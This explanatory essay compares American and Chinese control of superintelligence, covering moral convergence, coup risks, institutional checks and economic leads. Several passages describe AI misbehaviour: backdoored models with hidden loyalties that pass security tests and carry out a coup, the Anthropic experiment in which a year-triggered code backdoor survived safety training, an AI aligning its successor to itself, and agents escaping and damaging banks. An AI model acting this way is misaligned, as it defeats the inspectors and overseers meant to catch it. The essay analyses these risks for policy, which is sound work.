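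A ruler with a superintelligence could ask it what would be best. If there is a right answer, and learning it makes people want to act on it, then even a global dictator might create an excellent world. Forethought reports that a surprising number of people who read its drafts believed this.

Good advice would prevent some disasters. In the Great Leap Forward of 1958 to 1962, tens of millions of Chinese people starved, partly because officials reported harvests that did not exist. A superintelligence could have told Mao Zedong how much grain there really was. When two governments would act differently because one has its facts wrong, good advice should make them act more alike.

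The AI's advice would do less where rulers want different things. Forethought points out that politicians choose advisers who broadly share their outlook, and ask them how to act on it rather than whether it is mistaken. A ruler might tell the AI to take a religion or a party's doctrine for granted. Others might listen to the AI's moral reasoning and ignore it, just as someone might suspect that long reflection would favour spending their money on strangers, but still buy their partner a birthday present.

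Present agreement about values is a poor guide to whether people would still agree after much more reflection. Nearly everyone wants health and wealth, but partly because these are useful for almost any other goal. Once everyone has them, people have to decide what to use them for. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters might aim for uninterrupted bliss, which would horrify someone who values achievement or choice. Forethought compares this to people who start at the same spot and walk off in slightly different directions. They are still close after 10 metres but may be very far apart after 100 miles.

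Moral progress also does not show that all societies will end up with the same values. Slavery has lost its defenders and most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies, but these changes have several possible explanations. People may have become wiser. Liberal values may have spread because they suited industrial economies, in which case they could fade when human labour loses its value. They may also have spread because liberal countries won the major wars. If Germany had won the Second World War, people today might describe the spread of authoritarian values as progress.

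Forethought's main argument depends on whether moral realism is true, that is, whether there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks. If there are, a superintelligence might discover them, but they could be so strange or demanding that rulers would refuse to act on them. If there are not, rulers who start with different values have no common answer to find and little reason to end up with the same values. Even two people who wanted to create as much happiness as possible would have to agree on which experiences count as happiest and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently.

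The argument is strong evidence that rulers wouldn't agree exactly, but which country controls the AI may matter little even if they don't. If a happy, peaceful world is nearly as good as the best possible one, two rulers could disagree about a lot and both produce good futures. But MacAskill and his co-author think only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. MacAskill now estimates that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is 5 to 10% of what it could be, up from less than 1% in an earlier book.

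The difference between the two countries depends on how good a comfortable but unambitious world would be. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the best possible future is worth 100, that the United States has a 10% chance of reaching it and China a 4% chance, and that each otherwise produces the comfortable world. If that world is worth 90, the expected scores are 91.0 for the United States and 90.4 for China, a difference too small to justify large risks. If it is worth only 5, the expected scores are 14.5 and 8.8. The American score is then about 65% higher, though both are far below 100.

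### A design with nothing to fight over

Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to make the builder's identity irrelevant in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed having the AI work out what all living people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, rather than giving it a list of values. It would act only where those wishes agreed. For example, it would prevent an AI from killing people, because almost everyone would want to be protected from that, but it would not choose their pizza toppings, because they might never agree on them.

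One of Yudkowsky's aims was to avoid giving people a reason to fight over who programs the first superintelligence. He imagines a team of al-Qaeda programmers who are skilled enough to align an AI and humble enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building one. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he would refuse. The best advice he might accept would be to look beyond his present opinions and include everyone in the world. He would give them the same advice, so both sides have a reason to build the same thing.

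If every builder followed this advice, it would not matter which country built the AI first. But Yudkowsky excludes everyone who simply wants to rule the world or never doubts their own values. He says he does not know whether the remaining careful projects would have anything to fight over.

They might well disagree about whom to count. The Arbital commenter lists several candidates, including all living people equally, every creature that has wishes, everyone who has ever lived, and people in proportion to their present influence. China has about 17% of the world's population and the United States about 4%, so the choice between equal votes and votes weighted by influence would matter to both governments.

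Giving everyone an equal vote might also produce a terrible outcome. Arbital discusses the possibility that 90% of people, even after ideal reflection, would be happy to own artificial beings as slaves. It suggests letting the AI's builders veto the result, which protects the slaves but returns some special power to the builders. Thomas Cederborg, whom Yudkowsky credits with the objection, showed how a small minority could do harm too. He considered a negotiation in which everyone knows that a random person will become dictator if talks fail. Suppose that 1% of people want to create a hell that is 100 times as bad as the others' heaven is good. The expected value of failed talks is then 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, which is worse than nothing. The other 99% would do better to hand over everything in return for a promise not to create hell. Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out using a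 random dictator as the starting point for negotiation.

The proposal also comes too late to help with a race. Arbital recommends it for a project's second AI, because it would be much too difficult to get right on the first try. The first AI should do some limited task that removes the immediate danger. The winning state would hold all the power until the second was ready, and would then have to give it up. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build such an AI, look at its plans and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. They would be tempted to overrule it, as would a Communist Party whose AI recommended free elections, or an American president whose AI gave foreigners the same say as Americans.

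### Chinese and American rule compared

A comparison has to start from how the two governments behave now, although both have always had rivals. *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), a report from the American security think tank CNAS, compares their influence on the ethics of war, the power of the state, genetic engineering and catastrophic risks. It favors American leadership in all four. The ethics of war would matter much less once one state had no serious opponents, and catastrophic risks depend largely on safety practices. The power of the state and genetic engineering would matter more, since the controlling state could set the rules on both for everyone.

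CNAS judges that China is well ahead in developing AI for authoritarian government, with a large captive domestic market and growing exports. It also warns of China's record of unethical genetic research and control of reproduction. But it finds that the United States lacks a clear idea of how AI could strengthen democracy, and that American technology companies often accommodate or support authoritarian governments abroad. Because the report aims to help the United States win, these admissions about the American side are more credible than its general preference for that side.

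On the most favourable account of Chinese rule, its familiar faults would shrink. Repression might ease once the party felt safe, and central planning might work much better with a superintelligence to do it. Persecution of minorities might affect only a tiny share of the trillions of people who could one day live. This last argument is much weaker than it looks, since the share might be tiny because the government had absorbed minorities or prevented their growth. Leaving them out of the total would then reward the persecution.

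A better argument for American rule is that nobody yet knows which values are right. A country with open debate, competing parties and freedom of religion can discover and correct its mistakes much more easily than a single party with a fixed doctrine can. Over a long future, that ability could matter more than how good either country's values are today. This argument favours a kind of government rather than a nation or culture. Taiwan, for example, is a liberal democracy that shares much of mainland China's cultural heritage. The argument for American rule would be much weaker if the United States stopped being a liberal democracy.

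Forethought gives another reason to care about how widely a state shares its power. Suppose most people want a comfortable, conventional utopia, while a minority wants to fill space with as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, and each group would get almost everything it wanted. A fairly small group with good values might achieve a lot through such bargains, but only if it has something to bargain with, which it wouldn't under a ruler who owned everything. A society that let many groups keep their own wealth and beliefs would have a better chance of a very good future, even if most of its people had mediocre values.

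Foreigners have good reason to be sceptical of both countries. Only Americans, who are 4% of the world's people, can vote out a US president. In recent decades the United States has bombed and invaded more countries far from its borders than China has, so someone who lives far from both might feel safer with China in charge. But China's restraint may show only that it has been weaker, and neither country's record is a reliable guide to what it would do if nobody could fight back.

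American democracy might still help foreigners indirectly. Some voters care about people abroad, and once AI has made goods very cheap, sharing them would cost taxpayers little. Governments also give aid to win allies, but a state with no rivals would not need allies. Aid would then depend on the goodwill of the winning country's voters or rulers. Foreigners would be safer with rights that the winner could not easily withdraw, but they would have to obtain those rights before it became all-powerful.

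## Does the country matter more than the people in charge of the AI?

Particular people, not countries, give orders to AI systems. An American superintelligence might obey the president, a general, the head of a company or an engineer who had quietly changed its instructions. In *The Enlightened Absolutists*, the political scientist Andy Hall (2026) distinguishes three possible dictators (the company that controls the AI, the government, and the AI itself), and alignment protects people only from the last.

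As early as 2017, OpenAI co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman feared that control of the company would let Elon Musk make himself a dictator once it had built AGI, according to the version of Hall's essay in Reason (2026).

### Who holds the controls now?

American companies own their models and decide who may use them, but it can be hard to tell who has the final say inside a company. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its authority to dismiss Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes, so if the board dismissed him, he could replace its members and return.

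The American government has become more involved during 2026. In June, Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, days after Senator Bernie Sanders made a similar argument, according to Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026). A minority stake would bring in money but would not normally let officials control the models. In October, Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). A week earlier, Trump had said that the leading companies had signed a voluntary accord under which they would in effect police themselves. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence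 Force* (2026) notes that Trump did not say what powers the task force would have or who would oversee it. For now, company heads control the models from day to day, and the president can intervene. Congress has had little part in this.

Chinese companies also own their models, but none of them could openly defy the Communist Party. In November 2020, regulators stopped the record share sale of the financial company Ant Group less than two weeks after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticized them in public. The party could take over China's best AI much more easily than the US government could take over America's. China's leaders have been thinking about AGI for some time. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) cites the record of an April 2023 discussion in the Politburo, a body of about two dozen senior party leaders, chaired by Xi Jinping. Xi also heads the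 commission that commands the army, and China abolished the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018. It is harder to say whether the Politburo would control the AI together after a takeover or Xi would control it alone.

### AI that replaces the people rulers need

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Davidson explains in an AXRP podcast interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), that plotters without AI need many other people to join them or at least stand aside. Obedient AI soldiers, police and officials would remove that need.

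Recent events in South Korea show how much the people who carry out a leader's orders can matter. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Commanders later testified that they had not carried out an order to drag lawmakers out. Within hours of the declaration, 190 lawmakers got into the building and voted unanimously to end martial law. Robots that obeyed the president might have cleared the chamber before the vote.

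Chinese soldiers have resisted orders too, but with less effect. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but other officers carried out the order, and a court martial sent him to prison. China's army serves the Communist Party, while American soldiers swear an oath to the Constitution and have a duty to refuse clearly illegal orders. Replacing soldiers with obedient machines would therefore remove a stronger check in the United States than in China.

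Congress could require military AI to refuse illegal orders as well. But somebody would have to define an illegal order for the AI, and the rule would give little protection if the president's own lawyers wrote that definition or if officials could secretly retrain the AI. Congress would also have to act before the army depended on AI, because afterwards it might be unable to enforce the rule.

A government or company could stop depending on other people without anyone plotting it. Negele and colleagues describe a slower path, in which AI replaces most workers, wages collapse and income goes to the owners of computing power and models. Employees would also lose their influence inside AI companies. The staff's threat to quit, which brought Altman back, worked only because OpenAI could not run without them.

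Plotters who replaced people with AI would also endanger themselves. One reader of *AI-Enabled Coups* observed that such plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and could not easily use people to monitor it. A misaligned system could then take power for itself. A country where a coup is likely is therefore also more likely to lose control of its AI.

### Loyalties hidden in the AI

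The head of an AI project might not need to command any soldiers to stage a coup. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes military robots that pass the army's security tests, enter service, and then carry out a coup for the person who arranged their training. An AI with a hidden loyalty could also pass it on to any successors it helped design, so one act of tampering could affect every later model. Agent-4 in *AI 2027* similarly tries to align the next system to itself.

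Something like this is already possible on a small scale. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training a model to insert flaws in code is far easier than giving it a lasting plan for a coup, but an inspector who didn't know the trigger might miss either one.

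The United States has several leading AI companies, which could inspect one another's systems. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that governments buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers, so that a plotter would have to corrupt more than one. This would offer little protection if a president pressured all the suppliers at once, or if they all used the same AI to write their code.

Outside evaluators would help more, if they were really independent. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that AI companies give them the same access as employees, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators might go easy on a company if its backers paid their salaries or if they hoped to work there later. Karpf compares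 such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, which collapsed in an accounting scandal. The objection is particularly serious for hidden loyalties, because the evaluators might have to catch the head of the company that let them in.

In China, an AI would not need to hide its loyalty to the party. A hidden loyalty to one official, general or engineer would threaten Xi and the rest of the leadership, so they have a strong motive to look for it. But they would be looking for disloyalty to themselves. If Xi ordered an AI to be made loyal to him personally, no Chinese court or newspaper could safely expose it. An American engineer who found that an AI was loyal to one person could at least tell a reporter, a member of Congress or a rival company.

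### Exclusive access to the strongest models

A small group could also gain power by keeping the best AI to itself. Chan and colleagues' central estimate is that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. A manager who secretly diverted 1% of that capacity would have the equivalent of 200,000 researchers to work on hacking, propaganda or the plan for a coup, while everyone outside the group had only the older public models. Yoshua Bengio, in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, describes control of AI as already "extraordinarily concentrated".

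American institutions are formally strong but slow. Davidson warns in another interview, Gultasli's *Tom Davidson*, that democratic institutions may struggle to govern innovation at machine speed. If AI advanced at ten times its usual pace, an 18-month court case would span 15 years of ordinary progress. Congress and the courts could keep up better if they had equally capable AI, and *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends sharing the best systems with several parties. But an agency that wanted an advantage over China would be tempted to call such sharing a security risk.

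Exclusive access would also upset the balance of power inside the Chinese leadership. An official who controlled the best AI could spy on colleagues and predict what they would do. Other leaders would have good reason to demand access, since party rivals have sometimes removed even very powerful people. Xi has already removed many senior officers and officials, though, and any struggle over the AI would take place in private.

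### Can a constitution restrain a superintelligence?

Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh argue more generally in *Bounding Power ∞* (2024) that a superintelligence would create power so great that no institution could credibly limit it. Republics protect their citizens through constitutions that divide power between branches of government, and each branch can resist the others because none is overwhelmingly strong. A president who commanded a superintelligence could ignore a court ruling, and the court would have no way to enforce it. If they are right, the best anyone could hope for from a controlled superintelligence is a kind despot, even in a country with an excellent constitution.

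People would also struggle to judge whether such a system was acting properly, because overseers normally need to follow the reasoning of those they oversee.

The essay *By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy* applies similar reasoning to the race with China. In its scenario, the American defence research agency DARPA builds the first superintelligence, and the head of its training programme decides to seize power. Since nobody could resist, the essay concludes that it makes no difference whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds superintelligence first. One reader replied that there might be many superintelligences, which could police one another.

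According to the reply, both arguments assume that one AI will be far stronger than everything else. Dividing power works badly in that case, but if Congress, the courts, the army and several companies each had comparable AI, they might restrain one another much as they do now. *Liberty by Design* accepts that laws alone will not restrain an executive branch that runs on superintelligence, and calls on Americans to build checks strong enough to survive the election of a would-be tyrant. Building such checks seems feasible if takeoff takes years, but very difficult if it takes weeks.

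### How much of a democracy's advantage would survive?

The main reason to prefer an American victory is that the United States has elections, courts and open debate, so the case for it weakens as their chance of survival falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligence is worth 80 points under a working democracy and 50 under a few unaccountable people, whether American or Chinese. If s is the probability that American democracy survives, an American victory is worth 50 + 30s on average and a Chinese one 50. The gap is 27 points if s is 90%, but only 9 if s is 30%.

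On these figures, secrecy could lower the expected value even if it made the United States more likely to be first. If p is the probability that the United States is first and s is the probability that it then preserves democracy, the expected value is 50 + 30ps. An open effort with a 60% chance of coming first and a 90% chance of preserving democracy has an expected value of 66.2, compared with 57.2 for a secret one with an 80% chance of coming first and a 30% chance of preserving democracy. Even if secrecy made an American victory certain, the secret project's expected value would be only 59. A government that expected a much worse outcome under Chinese rule would accept more secrecy, but it would still have to account for the risk to its own constitution.

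The score of 50 for unaccountable Americans may be too high. Someone who seizes power illegally has shown that they are willing to break the law and betray colleagues, and they could be worse than a cautious party committee. The character of the person in charge would then matter more than the country.

Defenders of democracy can reply that damaged checks on power are better than none. As Hall argues, constitutions work by deterring abuses of power and don't have to make them impossible. Someone plotting to abuse power needs chips, electricity, money and usually some human help, all of which leave traces. A newspaper can report those traces, a judge can demand documents, and Congress can stop the funding.

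In another invented example, suppose a plot needs 20 people, and each has an independent 5% chance of exposing it in the United States but only a 1% chance in China, where exposure is more dangerous and less likely to help. The chance that somebody exposes the plot is 64% in the United States and 18% in China. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only three people, the chances fall to 14% and 3%, and the American advantage shrinks from 46 percentage points to 11.

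Exposure must also come early enough. South Korea's lawmakers stopped martial law because they reached the chamber in time and the government obeyed their vote. A free press offers less protection if the public learns about a superintelligence only after its owner has become too strong to remove.

Nobody can estimate s with much confidence. Negele and colleagues note that serious analysis of AI coups is recent and mostly theoretical, and that the technical and legal safeguards are still theoretical. The three mechanisms are plausible enough that a very high s is hard to defend, particularly in a fast and secret takeoff, but they give little reason to set s at zero.

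### Who ends up in control of each kind of project?

Since s depends partly on who runs the AI, how a country organises AI development may matter as much as which country it is. The table compares four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who commands the AI | Main protection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several companies | Company heads, unless the government steps in | Rivals with comparable AI | One company may pull far ahead |
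| One national project | The head of government and a few officials | Courts and lawmakers, if they know enough | One group controls all the best AI |
| Coalition of democracies | Mostly the strongest member | Allies who share votes, information and control | The host country may ignore its allies |
| International project | A council of governments | No country can use the AI alone | Delegates may collude, or a host may seize the equipment |

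Having separate AI companies protects people from a single ruler as long as no company gets far ahead. But competition also gives each company a reason to hurry, and none of their heads has to win an election. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Ackerman (2026) compares their AI to a weapon of mass destruction and wants the government to seize the companies. Ackerman also objects that the industry is embedding itself in the security state. Nationalisation could make that worse by putting the same security agencies in charge of the AI. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control in the name of safety or sharing wealth. That is a reason to be suspicious of such calls, though earlier technologies did not threaten to make their owners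 impossible to remove.

A single national project would put a few people in charge of all the country's best AI. It could protect model weights better and end the race between American companies, but it would remove the rivals who might notice a hidden loyalty, and it might provoke an attack from abroad. If it were as secret as the Manhattan Project, its most important decisions might be left to a handful of people, like the committee in *AI 2027*. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) adds the strategic objection that the United States can beat China at the frontier but not at centralisation, because China's system already suits concentrated power. If Congress approved a national project, it could reduce the danger by giving courts, both parties and independent inspectors access from the start.

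A coalition of democracies would give more people a say, but not an equal say. Negele and colleagues report that Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure and that its AI companies are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. The Netherlands makes machines that advanced chip factories need, but refusing to sell more of them would do little to stop an ally that already had the superintelligence. Formal voting rules might help. When the United States and its partners founded the satellite organisation Intelsat in 1964, the American member held 61% of the votes, but important decisions also needed support from other members. A similar rule for AI would protect the allies only if they could physically prevent the United States from using the AI without them.

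Which country came first would matter least under an international project that included China. Its members could spread the data centres among several countries and divide the digital keys, so that no member could run the best model without the others' approval. Chinese citizens would still have no vote on who represented them, and American and Chinese leaders might agree to use the AI against their own critics. The members would also have to give up control while one of them was still ahead. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority take over all dangerous nuclear work, but the United States would have kept its own bombs until the system was in place, and the Soviet Union rejected the proposal.

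## If several countries get advanced AI at about the same time, what does being first buy?

The country that invents a technology often gains less from it than the country that uses it most. Michael Faraday made the first electric generator in London in 1831, but by the 1920s American factories had replaced steam with electricity more fully than British ones had. German engineers built the first practical petrol cars in the 1880s, but in 1929 American factories made more than four-fifths of the world's cars. Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but the productivity boom of the 1990s happened in the United States, where computers had spread more widely.

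A slow takeoff could follow the same pattern. Several countries would reach advanced AI within months or a few years of one another, and each country's gain would depend largely on how well it used the technology.

### Why use can matter more than invention

In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding used cases like these to build a theory about general-purpose technologies, which have uses in most industries. His central claim, according to Wellisz's review for the International Monetary Fund, *Tomorrow's Electricity* (2024), is that countries rise by spreading such technologies across the whole economy, and that dominating a few new industries matters much less.

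Ding attributes the difference mainly to skills. A few brilliant people may be enough to invent a technology, but spreading it takes many ordinary engineers who can adapt it to local needs. During the first industrial revolution, British mechanics' institutes taught such people in night lectures. Germany had the most celebrated chemists of the late 19th century, but the United States applied basic chemical processes and machine tools in far more industries.

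Ding judged that the United States was better placed than China to spread AI, because it had more software engineers throughout its economy and its companies adopted new computing technology more readily. China's emphasis on putting AI to use therefore does not mean that the theory predicts a Chinese victory.

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects reviews of Ding's book and his reply. The reviewers mostly accept his history but doubt how far it can guide policy. Daniel Drezner points out that nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will be general-purpose, and that the benefits take decades to arrive, longer than most politicians will wait. David Kang thinks Japan failed to catch up mainly because it had far fewer people and then stagnated, growing by only 0.97% a year from 1990 to 2019. China has four times the American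 population, so it could match American output with a quarter of the output per person.

Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, because a large population also needs welfare and policing. Japan's output peaked at 71% of the American level in the early 1990s, and he puts China's at about 65% now. This only partly answers Kang's point, because Japan had already reached about 85% of American output per person and had little room left to catch up, while China still has plenty.

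Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI might differ from earlier technologies because it replaces workers and so drives its own spread. If AI can do an engineer's job, a country short of engineers could rent AI to do the work. The skills shortage that Ding considers so important would then matter less, and control over access to AI would matter more.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect even very capable AI to spread slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet. Factories gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. Owners had to rearrange whole buildings around the flow of work, and the benefits took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can kill people, as in medicine. In slides for a World Bank conference,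 Narayanan says he expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades. If so, a one-year lead in model quality would matter little, since most users would need far more than a year to make full use of the models they already had.

The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a technology can have gradual effects at first and still be a break from past technologies. AI companies have already adopted AI very quickly, as the rise in AI-written code at Anthropic shows. But a software company can test code immediately and use it without anyone's permission, whereas a hospital has to run trials and satisfy regulators. A lead might therefore bring benefits within months in software, but only after many years in medicine or construction.

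### Leading in different parts of AI

Colin Kahl, who ran defence policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, thinks the United States and China could each lead in some areas of AI. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), he considers four areas: the most capable models, computing power, influence over the technology that other countries adopt, and the use of AI in robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. American companies have far more computing power, but in January 2026 he judged that the gap between the two countries' best models was already marginal for many everyday tasks, such as translating documents or writing routine code. China could gain ground by selling cheaper, slightly worse models around the world and by building AI into machines. He expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", with no clear winner.

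The value of leading in one area depends on what is scarce. Suppose the United States had the best AI researchers and China had the most robots. American AI might design a better battery in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to mine the lithium and build the factory. As AI makes thinking less scarce, a country may gain more from being good at making things.

Some leads also last much longer than others. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Leaders in both have stayed ahead for decades because the work requires enormous investment and skills that people learn only by practice. Ideas about AI models spread faster. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasoned at length before answering, and said little about how it worked. Competitors learned from the release that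 the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek had a similar model four months later.

Arbel and Tokson also doubt that the first company to sell a product can keep its customers. Unlike a social network, an AI model mostly doesn't become more useful as more people use it, so users can switch to one that is cheaper, faster or more reliable. They acknowledge strong arguments on both sides. A company with more users can learn from their work, and a business that has rebuilt its procedures around one model may not want to do so again. But these are ordinary commercial advantages, like those that car makers and software companies have won and lost many times.

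### From AI to national power

In the CNAS report *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes supposes that one country has AGI and asks what it could do with it. He argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance. It would have to do particular valuable jobs more cheaply than the alternatives. He proposes five ways AGI could change the balance between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control, and political effects.

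AGI could raise growth by doing more work and speeding up research, but the steps it couldn't speed up would limit the gain. Suppose AI made 60% of the process of bringing a product to market a hundred times faster, while the other 40%, such as construction and safety trials, took as long as before. The whole process would be only about 2.5 times as fast. A country with slightly worse AI but much quicker building permits might get the product to market first.

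A country whose AI answers many of the world's questions could influence what people believe and which technical standards they use. It would not have this influence if foreign governments blocked the AI or their citizens distrusted it. An army would still have to buy, test and learn to use whatever the AI designs, so a good model alone would not give a country military power.

The leading country could lose power if it lost control of its AI. If AI agents escaped from an American company and damaged banks around the world, the US government might have to shut down the country's best system while China kept using a weaker one. The leader would also be the first country to find out what highly capable AI does when it fails.

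Being first could also help or hurt a government politically. It might use the proceeds of growth to become more popular, or face mass unemployment and unrest because its companies had automated faster than anyone else's. CNAS recommends programmes to cushion society against such effects. Abroad, the leading country could attract allies who want access to its AI, or frighten other countries into cooperating against it.

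Stokes also recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first. That advice makes sense only if the second country would still have time to catch up. By the same reasoning, Chinese spies would threaten an American lead.

### How a modest lead could become dominance

Compound growth could still make one country dominant after a slow takeoff, even without war. Suppose a country produces 25% of the world's output, roughly the American share, and AI raises its growth to 30% a year while everyone else grows by 3%. In ten years its economy becomes almost 14 times as large, while the rest of the world's grows by about a third. The country then produces about 77% of the world's output. But if the others match its growth rate after two years, its share stops rising at about 35%.

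| Years before the others match its growth | Share of world output it then keeps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 77% |

No large economy has ever grown by 30% a year, and most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much. But in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay, Aschenbrenner thinks growth could reach tens of per cent a year once robots do all physical work. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, RAND, 2025) models economies in which AI agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce. By 2045, these economies have a growth advantage of at least 25 percentage points over economies that use AI only as a tool.

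The table assumes that a country's share stays the same once the others have caught up in growth. Tom Davidson disputes this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Today a country can spend its output on more machines but cannot quickly produce more workers. With advanced AI and robots it could do both, and the new workers would produce more output to spend on still more workers. Growth would then keep speeding up, and larger economies would grow faster than smaller ones with the same technology. In Davidson's simple model, output after t years is

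Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the output at the start and k is a constant. Each economy's growth rate is k times its current size. Take one economy of size 2 and another of size 1, with k at 0.03, so that they begin by growing at 6% and 3% a year. The larger economy is 3.5 times the size of the smaller after 10 years and 11 times after 15. After about 17 years the formula makes its output infinite, so the model can describe only a period of acceleration before energy, land or materials run short.

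Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. If the United States, with 25% of world output, tried to grow without trading with others, the remaining countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country would need more than half of world output, alone or with allies, to stay ahead. The United States and its allies already produce that much together. Davidson adds that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and that a comparable gain from AI could take the United States alone to about 70%.

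Breaking off trade would reduce output at first, because no country makes everything it needs. The United States would have to work out for itself how the Dutch company ASML builds its chip-printing machines. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. An economy that doubled every year would make up that loss in less than two years, so a government intent on dominance might accept it.

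The spread of technology is a more serious obstacle, and Davidson is unsure whether a leader could overcome it. American companies would want to sell AI to a German manufacturer, whose workers could follow the AI's instructions to build better robots in their existing factory. Those robots could then build more robots in Germany. If several American companies competed for the contract, the manufacturer might keep most of the profit. The American government could forbid such sales, but American companies would lose an enormous amount of money, and Chinese companies might take their customers.

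Davidson thinks the United States could probably outgrow the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop this spread. An alliance might extend today's export controls on chips to shut out authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in Washington might also stop the spread, since it could use obedient AI to run the economy and block any sale that helped foreigners. In that case, the United States would already have lost its democracy, which is the main reason to want it in charge.

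Allies might also hesitate to band together, because if countries with 51% of world output can leave the other 49% behind, a little over half of that group could later do the same to the rest. Davidson thinks a common ideology or binding promises might ease this fear. A single country would not have this problem, because its government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects secrets to be much easier to keep once AI does all the research, because no human employees would know the important ideas and be able to sell them or take them to a rival. This is a good point about research, but if a country exports robots, its customers could still learn from taking them apart.

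A country whose lead lasted long enough might make it permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that briefly produced 90% of the world's output might claim 90% of the energy in the solar system and keep it after the others had caught up in technology. Rivals would see the danger and might use force to stop it while they still could.

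### How often do leads close?

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, simulated a leader and a follower 4,000 times under widely varying assumptions. The model tracks the gaps in how good their AI is, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. The leader's initial advantage lasts 3 to 24 months. In about a fifth of the runs, the gap closed. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the two moved apart more slowly, and after 20 years the leader's income was only about 30% higher on average.

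These shares depend heavily on the range of assumptions, so they are not probabilities. One number in the model determines whether a lead in AI quality reinforces itself, which happens at any value above zero. Sytsma picked that number at random between −0.30 and 0.50, so more than 60% of the runs had a self-reinforcing lead built in. Those runs produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. Only 82 of the roughly 1,500 other runs produced a gap that large, nearly all because the leader spent its extra income on more hardware. Dominance without recursive self-improvement is therefore possible in the model but rare.

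A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the gap closed. When investment responded quickly, a 3-month lead led to a hundredfold gap in 46% of runs, compared with 62% for a 24-month lead. How quickly AI spreads between countries matters at least as much as the length of the initial lead.

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. Strong measures to restrict the leader's chips, supply chains and AI development prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases where the lead in AI quality was not self-reinforcing, but in only 12% of those where it was. The simulation leaves out loss of control and assumes that AI can replace human workers completely, so it probably overstates the value of a lead.

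### Values in exported models

A country can gain influence through AI without growing faster than other countries. American start-ups and large companies are adopting Chinese open models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt. The Republican chairs of two House committees have called this a security risk in a report, according to the news site The Record. They cite companies including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor. They warn that removing the Chinese models later would take years. They want to bar them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and call for more investment in American open models.

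An open model gives its builder less power over users than a closed one does. A company that has downloaded a Chinese model can run it on its own computers, and the Chinese government cannot switch it off. An American company can cut off a foreign customer of its closed model, or the US government can order the company to suspend the model, as happened with Anthropic's Fable 5. Users of open models still depend on the builder for the next version, which it may keep private.

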